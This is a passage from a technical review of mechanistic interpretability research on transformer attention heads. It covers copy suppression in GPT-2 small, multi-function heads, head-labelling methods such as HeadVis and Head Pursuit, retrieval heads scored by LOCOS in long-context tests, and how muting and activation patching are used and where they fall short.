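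A small change to the prompts can overturn a description. Wang and colleagues' results suggested that the position signal in the name task depends on the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the names, added filler at the start and put more text between those two mentions. They then patched the induction layers' attention outputs from these prompts into the original run. The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. When they changed only the "and" in "Mary and John" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent. The signal therefore seems to record whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

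### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small had two task-based labels. It was a negative name mover on the name task, and an "anti-induction" head on repeated random tokens, where it works against the token that induction heads promote. McDougall and colleagues argue in *Copy Suppression* that both behaviours follow from one rule with three steps:

1. Earlier components promote a word that is already in the context. After "All's fair in love and", they promote "love".
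2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes against "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To see whether this happens in ordinary text, they muted the head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. Half of the head's reduction in the model's loss came from 5 per cent of the predictions. In a sample of those predictions, 80 per cent met three conditions: the logit lens at the head's input ranked a word from the context in its top ten, that word was one of the two the head attended to most, and it was one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

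They also tested the rule on the head's weights, without running any text. For the OV circuit, they computed what the head would write if it attended to a single word. For 84.7 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten words that the head would suppress most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of" and "the". For the QK circuit, they used a word's unembedding column as the query, as if the model were about to predict that word, and scored every word in the vocabulary as a possible target of attention. The predicted word scored highest 95.7 per cent of the time. It ranked much lower when the query was the word's representation as an input, so the head matches a prediction to an earlier word and doesn't merely look for repeats of the current word.

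The rule also explains part of the compensation in the name task. When the researchers muted the name movers, head 10.7 and the other negative head together accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair by later components.

### How much of the head the rule explains

A head that passes all these tests may still do other things. McDougall and colleagues therefore ablated everything in head 10.7 except copy suppression. They kept only the writes from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the logit lens ranked as the most likely next tokens. They then projected each remaining write onto the attended token's unembedding column and kept only the negative components.

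They scored the result with the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, averaged over OpenWebText:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule only}}}{D_{\text{muted}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{rule only}}$ is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{muted}}$ is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. Limiting which tokens the head could read from preserved 95.2 per cent, while limiting what it could write preserved 81.1 per cent, so most of the loss came from limiting what it could write.

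This is unusually strong evidence for a label, but the 76.9 per cent figure depends on several choices. The share fell to 45 per cent when the researchers scored the absolute change in loss at each token. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the same kind of muting also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a high score doesn't by itself identify a copy suppressor. The test also kept the head's real attention weights. When the researchers rebuilt those weights using only the unembedding directions of the words being predicted, they recovered 25 per cent of the effect. Adding related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting two extra numbers for every token raised this to 61 per cent. The rule therefore describes what the head writes better than what triggers its attention.

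The head lowered the loss on average, but it raised the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowered it. Its direct contribution shifted GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Unlike the entropy neurons, it does this by lowering the scores of particular words, so the effect is visible in its vocabulary projection. The head also affects the output when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact.

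Copy suppression appears in other models, but the two task labels don't always apply to the same head. In Llama 2 7B and 13B, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copied words in ordinary text but show no anti-induction on random tokens. The effects were much smaller than in GPT-2, and the heads did not split into promoters and suppressors on the name task as they do in GPT-2.

### How copying and suppression develop in training

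The rule describes a model after training. McDougall and colleagues did not know why such heads form, but suggested that they might correct naive copying by heads in earlier layers. One way to test this is to see whether copying or its suppression develops first during training.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the name task throughout training. Early in training, all three preferred the wrong name for a time. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160M model chose the right name only 32 per cent of the time, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Nine other training runs of the same size showed the same dip.

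To find the cause, they selected heads whose muting helped at this point and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name. On new prompts, this raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. They then changed which name these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, without changing the rest of the prompt. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, so the heads were copying that name.

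The head that later did most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive during the dip. In the 160M model, head 8.9 gave the second mention less than 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000, 85 per cent at step 3,000 and 93 per cent at the end of training. Its projection onto the repeated name went from −0.03 to −1.34 and then to −6.22. When Dahiya and Blondin put the finished head's weights into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, 35 per cent of the way to its final value. Equivalent transplants closed 68 per cent of the gap in the 410M model and 41 per cent in the 1B model.

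This order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to copying, but doesn't prove it. As Dahiya and Blondin note, the training data could produce the same order, and testing this would require changing how copying develops. Their suppressing heads may also differ from head 10.7, because they suppress the repeated name, which helps the right answer, whereas head 10.7 suppresses the right name. The study also didn't test whether these heads' attention depends on an earlier prediction, as copy suppression requires.

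*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) shows how similar patterns can arise in different ways. In its toy model, one head first copied a shrinking share of the vocabulary, then switched to suppressing what another head copied. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't be reading the other's output. Whether someone labeled it a copying head or a suppressing head would also have depended on when in training they examined it.

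### Heads with several jobs

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second", are an example of how a head's label can be correct but incomplete. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified these heads from their weights. They counted a head if its OV circuit favoured the next item for more than half of the entries in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

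They then ran the strongest one in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, on 128 passages from the Pile. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. Another third came from copying, from promoting some larger number than the one attended to, and from acronyms. After "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (", for example, the head promotes "GS". The remaining 28.7 per cent fitted none of these categories. The shares are approximate because the categories were fairly loose, but a label based on the weights alone would not have covered most of the head's benefit.

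Kissane and colleagues studied all 144 heads in GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions. These directions, called features, ideally each have one meaning. For each head, they inspected the ten features most closely tied to it. All ten were closely related to each other in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two jobs. To check one case without the autoencoders, they muted each head in layer 10 on two artificial tasks. Head 10.2 mattered most for both copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing the random-looking end of a web address.

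The 90 per cent figure depends on human judgement about which features are related, and features that look unrelated may share a rule nobody has noticed. For example, someone who knew only the two task labels for head 10.7 could have counted it as having two separate functions.

Results from a larger model are similar. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B on four novels into twelve categories, such as the previous token or an earlier occurrence of the current word. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave its main category only 23 per cent of its attention, excluding attention to tokens that heads default to when no others are relevant. But the categories describe where a head attends rather than what it writes, so a head with a single function can spread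 its attention across several of them. A copy suppressor would do this if the word to suppress were sometimes near and sometimes far away.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Anthropic researchers examined individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows a head's attention across many texts and breaks that attention down into the features that drive it.

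They already knew one early-layer head for helping the model keep track of the width of a line of text. On ordinary text it did three unrelated things:

- It attended from one line break to the previous one, which was the known job.
- It joined the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It joined the parts of years, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776".

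The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each job, and the three jobs covered most of the examples that the researchers saw. The description of the third job was slightly wrong. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, but when the researchers put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Individual examples had suggested that it handled them all. The researchers don't explain the cut-off, and it might be different in another sentence.

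A second head was named for its behavior on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its letter. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. In other texts it picked out a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue, so Luger and colleagues now think it finds whatever content the model has marked as relevant and helps repeat it. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, which is consistent with the head doing a single job. The head's key weights also made features for different kinds of relevant content similar, though these features were almost unrelated in the residual stream. But the researchers checked only a few examples and aren't fully convinced. Their description of the head is also too imprecise to determine which texts would contradict it.

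The third head seemed to follow a clear rule on constructed prompts. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "*five cities* are all cities in *country*", with one foreign city in each list. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, against 20 per cent expected by chance. This is because the head's weights give a country a query that points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine −0.47) and is nearly orthogonal to the keys of cities elsewhere (0.01), so the country's own cities lose attention and the foreign city keeps it. "Suppression" here means reducing attention, whereas head 10.7 lowers a word's logit.

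The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had no odd one out, and some weren't about places at all. In one example, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, so the rule still applied in a way, because Ivory Coast was the odd country in a text about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 0.08. But replacing it with the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, so being a different country explains only part of the original 0.87. These results show where the head attends, but they don't establish how much its output changes the next word.

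### Why a list of top words may blend several jobs

A neuron always writes along one direction, so its word list changes only in strength or sign. A head can write in many directions (64 in GPT-2 small), so it can send different signals for different tasks. Later components can distinguish these signals, as Luger and colleagues point out, but a word list averaged over many texts mixes them together.

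Suppose a head copies digits in half of its texts and completes web addresses in the other half, with these made-up scores:

| Token | Score when copying digits | Score when completing addresses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| "Qx" | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| comma | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The comma ranks first in the average list, although it is not the strongest word in either job. A list from a single text shows only one of the two jobs.

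Even an accurate list of a head's top words can leave out how the head chooses where to attend. In one *HeadVis* example, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme, then copies the line break. Its top word is a line break, as it would be for a head that copied line breaks regardless of rhyme, because the rhyme matching happens entirely in the QK circuit.

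### What Head Pursuit gains from many samples

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, look for a small set of words that together reconstruct a head's writes across a whole dataset. They start with the head's write on each of $n$ samples and choose the word

$$p = \arg\max_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| r_i \cdot u_w \right|$$

where $u_w$ is the word's unembedding column and $r_i$ is the part of the write on sample $i$ that the words chosen so far don't explain. At the start, $r_i$ is the whole write. After each choice they refit all the chosen words to the writes, subtract the result and choose again.

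The subtraction keeps near-duplicates from filling the list. Once "American" is in, "Americans" has little left to explain. In the made-up example, the comma would still come first if the three columns were equally long and perpendicular. But "7" and "Qx" would follow, and the fitted weights would show which samples used each. Basile and colleagues compared the method with a simpler one that counts which words most often appear among the logit lens's top five. These are four heads they selected in Mistral 7B, on trivia questions:

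| Head and label | Head Pursuit | Most frequent logit-lens words |
|---|---|---|
| 18.27, "Politics" | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| 24.20, "Nationality" | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| 25.14, "Months" | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
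| 30.28, "Numbers" | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The new lists are more varied and mostly easier to label, though "COVID" is an odd first word for a politics head. Because the formula takes an absolute value, it treats a word that the head suppresses like one that it promotes, so a list of months could belong to a head that suppresses months. For this table, the researchers also first averaged each head's output over all the tokens in a question, which mixes any different functions the head has at different positions.

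They tested the labels by reversing the sign of heads' outputs, ranking heads by how well a fixed set of words, such as colours, reconstructs those outputs. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, reversing the top 16 colour heads cut the number of colour words in captions to 18 per cent of normal, while a standard caption-quality score stayed at 91 per cent. Reversing 16 heads chosen by their average logit-lens scores left 76 per cent of the colour words, and reversing random heads caused no reduction. Results were less consistent elsewhere. In Gemma 3 12B, reversing 8 colour heads left 33 per cent of the colour words, but reversing 32 left 106 per cent.

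Reversing a head makes it suppress the words it used to promote, which is a stronger change than removing the head. The drop to 18 per cent therefore doesn't mean that these heads normally account for 82 per cent of the colour words. A head with a high rank for colours may also have other functions.

A better test of a label is whether it carries over to other data. Reversing sixteen heads that Basile and colleagues chose on photographs of house numbers cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 12 per cent of normal, while reversing heads chosen on satellite images left it almost unchanged. This supports "digits" as a label. Basile and colleagues make a similar claim about traffic signs, many of which contain numbers, but the evidence is weaker because reversing the satellite heads also cut accuracy, to between 61 and 67 per cent, compared with between 40 and 53 per cent for the digit heads.

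### What would justify naming a head

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to naming heads after the tasks on which researchers found them, because most heads do several things and separate labels hide how heads are related. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that muting alone shows that a head is important, but not which function it serves. Muting head 10.2 hurts the prediction of both digits and web addresses, so someone who tested only one would miss the effect on the other.

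A head should get a general name only if a rule describes when it acts, where it attends and what it writes, precisely enough for someone to judge whether a new passage fits. The answer-selection head doesn't have such a rule yet. The rule must also hold on a random sample of ordinary text as well as on the head's strongest examples, which show only its most extreme behaviour. Varying one part of a prompt systematically, as Luger and colleagues did with years, can reveal limits that don't appear in those examples.

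The most direct evidence comes from removing everything a head does except the named behaviour and measuring how much of the head's effect remains, as McDougall and colleagues did. Running the same test on other heads gives a baseline score for heads without that behaviour. For a head with several functions, the equivalent test would be to split it into heads that each perform one function and together reproduce its output. Luger and colleagues propose this for their line-width head but haven't done it.

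Testing only on ordinary text can also miss an important job, because such text may rarely require it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that some heads in Gemma 2 2B pick up a task from examples in the prompt and pass it on. On generic text, the same heads were among the easiest to predict from average attention patterns, so their behavior there would not have suggested this role. A task-based name is still useful if it states its scope. "Lowers the repeated name on the name task" is a fair description of head 8.9 in Pythia 160M, but calling it a "copy suppression head" would require the tests already done on head 10.7.

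## Heads that retrieve answers from long documents

Predicting ordinary text seldom requires finding one fact in a long document. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used this task for a large comparison of head projections with muting in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. In six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, they picked the heads that write most strongly toward the right answer, muted them and checked whether the model could still answer.

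### Choosing heads by where they read

Earlier work chose retrieval heads by their attention. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. For each token the model generated in its answer, they credited a head if the position it attended to most was inside the hidden sentence and held that same token. The head's score was the share of the hidden sentence's tokens credited to it.

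Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1. Muting the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's test score below 50 out of 100, while muting random heads lowered scores much less.

This score can miss a head that attends to one word and writes another, because the attended token has to match the generated one. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) had already made this criticism, but its alternative still relied on attention, whereas Gema and colleagues scored what a head writes.

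### A question that shares no words with the sentence

Their test material came from NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) designed to stop models from finding the planted sentence by matching words in the question. One planted sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

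In this example, the answer "Yuki" appears in the planted sentence, although Gema and colleagues say the model must work out the answer from the sentence's meaning and may not find it in the words. The model has to infer which sentence answers the question, but it can then copy the name from that sentence. A head that scores well on NoLiMa may therefore only copy, while other components make the connection to Dresden.

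The best head under Wu and colleagues' score got 0.97 on their own kind of test but 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute the drop to attended tokens that don't match the generated ones. Part of it may come from Wu and colleagues' formula, which divides by the length of the planted sentence. If Gema and colleagues kept that divisor, a head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token sentence would score only 0.08.

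### Scoring what a head writes from each position

Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS, starts from the head projection split by source position. For the answer token $y$ that the model is about to generate, position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_{j}^{h} = \alpha_{h,j}\,(x_j W_{OV}^{h})\cdot u_y$$

through head $h$. This leaves out the final normalisation. Gema and colleagues argue that the omission doesn't change the ranking of heads at a given step, which is true of the division but not of the learned gain.

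The paper illustrates the score with made-up numbers. A planted sentence connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the model is about to answer "Yuki". Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but the head's output is perpendicular to the "Yuki" column, so $\phi$ is about 0. Head B gives it a weight of only 0.08, but its output points toward the "Yuki" column, and its $\phi$ is 1.3. A score based on attention would select head A, while LOCOS selects head B.

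When head B reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", it may be copying a name that an earlier head moved to that position.

A head that raises "Yuki" equally from every position in the document isn't retrieving anything. LOCOS therefore subtracts what an average stretch of the other text contributes:

$$S_h = \operatorname{mean}\left[\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{planted}} \phi_j^h \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{planted}} \phi_j^h\right]$$

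Here $m$ is the length of the planted sentence and $N$ is the number of tokens in the context. The mean is over the steps at which the model generates the answer, and it includes only trials that the model answers correctly.

In the paper's worked example, which again uses invented numbers, the planted sentence takes up 12 of 3,000 tokens and contributes 4.7 to the head's push toward "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, which the formula scales down to 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. Yet more than 90 per cent of the push comes from outside the planted sentence. A high score means that the sentence contributes far more per token than the rest of the document, even if it contributes less in total.

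### Muting a head by replacing its query

The models were Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo 3.1 (32 billion). The contexts ran from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the sentence was planted at ten depths. These contexts are short for models of this kind, some of which accept 128,000 tokens or more.

Gema and colleagues muted the top-ranked heads and tested each model on 800 trials that they had not used for the ranking. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares, in order, with the right one, so a score of 0 means the two have no words in common.

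They muted a head by replacing its query vector with the head's average query over 50 trials. The OV circuit keeps working, so the head still writes something, but it can no longer choose where to read according to the question. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform. If it were exactly uniform over 3,000 tokens, a 12-token sentence would receive 0.4 per cent of it. An average query doesn't guarantee that, because some tokens' keys may still attract more attention than others. (An appendix on the software describes setting the queries to zero instead, which would make the attention exactly uniform.)

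In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the output of the heads they studied, because a head with an altered query can still write to the stream. Here, the muted model loses what the head would have retrieved and receives a blend of unrelated text instead. According to the paper's appendix, the replacement also applies at every token position, whereas LOCOS measures only what heads write when the model generates the answer. Some of the damage could therefore come from disrupting what the heads do while the model reads the document.

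### What muting did to the answers

Qwen3 8B scored 0.401 before any muting. Its scores afterwards depended heavily on how Gema and colleagues had chosen the heads:

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads muted | 50 heads muted |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from literal questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

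Muting random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 at every number tested, so the collapse is specific to the chosen heads. Fifty heads are about 4 per cent of the 1,152 in this model. Muting the top 50 LOCOS heads also lowered the scores of four of the other five models to near zero, and that of Qwen3 32B to 0.077.

The strongest published baseline in this comparison reaches 0.292. It is the better of two versions of a single score from 2024. Gema and colleagues discuss several newer attention-based scores but didn't test them.

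The LOCOS paper does include a stricter comparison, which keeps the contrast between the planted sentence and the other text but replaces $\phi$ with the attention weight alone, so it does not measure what the head writes. On Qwen3 8B, muting the 50 heads that this comparison ranked highest left a score of 0.148. Roughly half of LOCOS's advantage over the published baseline therefore came from the contrast and half from the projection.

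The projection also helped on Gemma 3 12B and on Qwen3 32B, where the scores were 0.077 for LOCOS and 0.346 for attention alone. It made little difference on Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1. On Gemma 3 27B, muting the top heads ranked by attention alone did more damage than muting the top heads ranked by LOCOS, both with 20 heads muted and with 50. With 20 muted, the model scored 0.118 under the attention ranking and 0.369 under LOCOS.

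Gema and colleagues tried to explain this exception by passing the heads' outputs through a tuned lens, which can correct for some of what later layers do. This closed much of the gap when they muted many heads, but muting only the top-ranked heads did less damage than it did with plain LOCOS. They conclude that the projection makes the selection more reliable across models, but not that it always finds the most important heads. The results support this, though the difference in reliability rests on three wins, two ties and one loss across six models.

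### Reading and writing in models that see images

Park and colleagues more directly separated finding the relevant item from passing on information about it, using four models that accept images as well as text. Each prompt contained several photographs and a question about one of them, such as the one showing a zebra. They ranked all 1,152 heads in each model by how often the head attended most to the right photograph. They then ranked the heads by how well a small trained network could pick out that photograph from 1,200 candidates using the head's output.

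Between 35 and 47 heads appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, whereas two random lists of 100 would share about nine. Heads that rank highly for reading therefore tend to rank highly for writing too, though the overlap is far from complete. On a separate set of questions about multiple images, muting the shared heads hurt performance most consistently. Muting heads that ranked highly only for reading hurt it modestly, and muting those that ranked highly only for writing had little more effect than muting random heads.

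This supports a score like LOCOS, which requires a head both to attend to the right place and to write something useful. The comparison isn't entirely even, because heads on both lists probably rank higher on each than heads on only one. A trained network can also detect information in a head's output that the model never uses, which may be why the writing-only heads mattered so little. LOCOS avoids this problem by using the model's own unembedding matrix, but it can only detect information that already points toward the answer word.

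### What else the muting damaged

A broken model would also score zero on NoLiMa, so Gema and colleagues muted the same heads and asked questions that need no document, such as which country Paris is in, who the mother of Jesus is, and what 47 + 23 equals. Accuracy stayed near its normal level.

This rules out general collapse, but the questions are very short. In a 15-token prompt, a head with uniform attention gives each token about 7 per cent of its attention, so losing control over where the head attends may do much less harm than it would over thousands of tokens. A task with a long context and no hidden fact would separate the two explanations better. The random-head results help, because disturbing 50 randomly chosen heads in a long context does little harm.

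In five of the six models, muting the heads also reduced performance on ordinary planted-sentence tests, where the question and the answer share words and no inference is needed. The drop was smaller than on NoLiMa in every model. Gema and colleagues suggest that some of the heads write the answer in both settings and others only when the link between question and answer is indirect. But NoLiMa answers can also be copied from the text, so muting the same copying heads could cause both drops, and the drop on NoLiMa could be larger because its questions are harder.

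In Qwen3 8B, muting the top 50 heads also lowered accuracy on two benchmarks that were not used to rank them. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. A BABILong question might be where a football is after several people have carried it from room to room. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

Results for the other models were less clear. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, muting the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight and lowered it more than muting the alternatives in six. Muting random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12. On MuSiQue, muting the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' score lowered accuracy more than muting the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo 3.1. On BABILong, muting the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' score slightly raised accuracy in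 three models, while muting the LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

### Is the result circular?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer. Removing such a head will lower that logit whether or not the head retrieves anything, so the experiment may only confirm that the heads meet the selection criterion.

Gema and colleagues answer this objection by muting the heads at the bottom of their ranking, whose scores are all negative. They take a negative score to mean that the head raises the answer's logit mainly from outside the planted sentence. If the objection were right, they argue, muting these heads should also hurt performance. In every model, however, performance stayed close to its level when random heads were muted.

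The weakness is that a negative score can have two causes. A head can get one by raising the answer from text outside the planted sentence, or by attending to the planted sentence and suppressing the answer, a possibility included in the paper's own analysis of the formula. Suppression is the more likely cause of a strongly negative score because of the scaling. With 12 planted tokens out of 3,000, the formula divides the contribution from the other text by 249. To score −2, a head that only raised the answer from the other text would need a total contribution of 498, whereas a head that suppressed the answer from the planted sentence would need only −2. Many of the bottom heads may therefore resemble the copy suppressor in GPT-2 small. Muting such heads should help the answer if it has any effect, so the lack of harm is weak evidence about the objection.

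Other results in the paper answer it better. The attention-only ranking doesn't use the answer's logit, yet muting its top 50 heads lowered Qwen3 8B's score most of the way to zero. Muting the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on MuSiQue and BABILong, although those heads weren't selected for raising the logits of the answers in these benchmarks. A more direct test would rank heads by their total projection onto the answer, regardless of where that projection comes from, and mute those that score highly on this measure but poorly on LOCOS.

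These results make it unlikely that the collapse is an artefact of selection, but they don't establish that each selected head retrieves the answer itself. A head that writes "Yuki" at the last step may depend on earlier heads that found the sentence, just as the name movers in GPT-2 small depend on the steering heads. Those earlier heads could score near zero on LOCOS, because what they write need not point toward any answer word.

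### Why patching picks different heads

Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They ran each model once with the planted sentence and once with the sentence removed or scrambled, then copied one head's activation from the first run into the second. The head's score was how much this changed the logit difference between the right answer and its highest-scoring alternative.

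The ten highest-ranked heads under this test included only two of the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. Two random lists of ten from the 1,152 heads in Qwen3 8B would share 0.09 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but it is too small for the projection to replace the patching test.

The paper suggests that parallel heads compensate for one another, which would make each head look unimportant on its own. That explains why muting a head in an intact run has a small effect, but it doesn't fit this experiment, which restores a head in a damaged run. There, a head that is sufficient on its own would stand out.

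The two scores also measure different things. Patching includes everything that later components do with the restored write, whereas LOCOS counts only the direct effect. A head with a small direct effect can therefore rank highly under patching if later heads amplify it. Because LOCOS doesn't subtract a rival's logit, as patching does, a head that raised the logits of all names near the planted sentence equally would still get full credit. A direct write may also never reach the output. In Gemma 3 12B, LOCOS ranked several layer-0 heads highly that patching didn't, and Gema and colleagues accept that later layers may cancel those writes, as they do with the early head that Janiak and colleagues studied.

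Most of the top heads from both methods were in the upper layers of Qwen3 8B. The paper takes this as evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of projecting onto the output. The evidence is fairly weak, because patching tends to favour late heads for a different reason. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from a late layer of an intact run already carries the results of all the intact layers before it.

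### Why a set can matter when its members do not

Gema and colleagues recommend treating their top heads as important collectively, not necessarily one by one. In the simplest case, the heads' effects add up without any interaction between them. Suppose "Yuki" leads its nearest rival by 5 logits, and ten heads each add 0.8 to that lead. Muting any one of them leaves a lead of 4.2, so the model still answers "Yuki", but muting all ten leaves the name 3 logits behind. ROUGE-L compares only the words the model produces, so it would show no change with one head muted and a complete failure with all ten muted.

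Self-repair widens the gap further. Heads may also divide the content between them. When Wu and colleagues muted only the strongest retrieval heads, the models tended to recover part of the hidden sentence, such as the sandwich but not Dolores Park. As they muted more heads, the models more often invented the whole answer.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) measured how often muting a group of heads has an effect that muting any single member does not. They showed models pictures of oddly coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, muting 21 heads together often changed the answer from the usual colour to the one in the picture. In 85.5 per cent of those cases, no single head produced the same change when muted alone. In PaliGemma 3B, however, one head accounted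 for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect, so such effects are not always spread across many heads.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a similar range for copying repeated text. Muting five known induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of a model's copying ability, depending on the model. Muting a larger group of closely connected heads that included all five removed 94.7 per cent.

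Testing one component at a time is a poor way to find such interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared patching two attention outputs separately with patching both at once, in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Patching both made the interaction they were looking for more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square, in 171 of 185 runs. A visible interaction can still be small. For one pair of heads in the GPT-2 name task, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6 per cent when they held the later head's output fixed.

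Muting a group of heads together also doesn't show which of them are needed. If only 15 of the 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3 8B contributed to the score, muting all 50 would still reduce it to 0.000. Muting many random subsets of the 50, as Kim and colleagues did with heads that read images, would help to identify the heads that contribute.

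## Changing the context or cutting it back

Muting retrieval heads damages the model's ability to read the document. Researchers can also leave the model intact and change the text. If they remove the sentence about Yuki and the model no longer answers "Yuki", the prediction depended on that sentence, whichever heads carried the information.

### A false sentence against a remembered fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which the text points to one next word and the model's memory to another. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", for example, the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". They built 10,000 such prompts for GPT-2 small and another set for Pythia 6.9B. GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher logit than the true one 96 per cent of the time.

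They then applied the logit lens at every position and layer of GPT-2 small. In the early layers, the true word scored highest at the subject, "iPhone". The first feed-forward block alone raised the true word's average logit there from 0.90 to 1.93 in the second sentence. The false word scored highest at its own position, which is partly expected because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score output words. At the last position, both words' logits climbed from below 1 to around 15. The false word began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and its lead kept growing.

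To see which heads produced this lead, they projected each head's write at the last position. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favoured the false word. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true one and supplied about 70 per cent of the head contributions in that direction. In the name task, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers, and 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name movers. All of these heads attend mainly to "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 help "Apple" only by lowering the logit of "Google", by about 1.1 each, which is consistent with copy suppression.

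Muting heads 10.7 and 11.10 together cut the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied by 5 each head's attention weight from the last position to the false word, the share rose from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 per cent.

Multiplying two of GPT-2 small's 33,264 attention weights is a very small edit, but an unnatural one. A head's weights normally sum to one, but the multiplication comes after the softmax, so a weight of 0.4 becomes 2.0. Ortu and colleagues tried four multipliers and kept the one that produced the most true answers, so 50 per cent is a best case.

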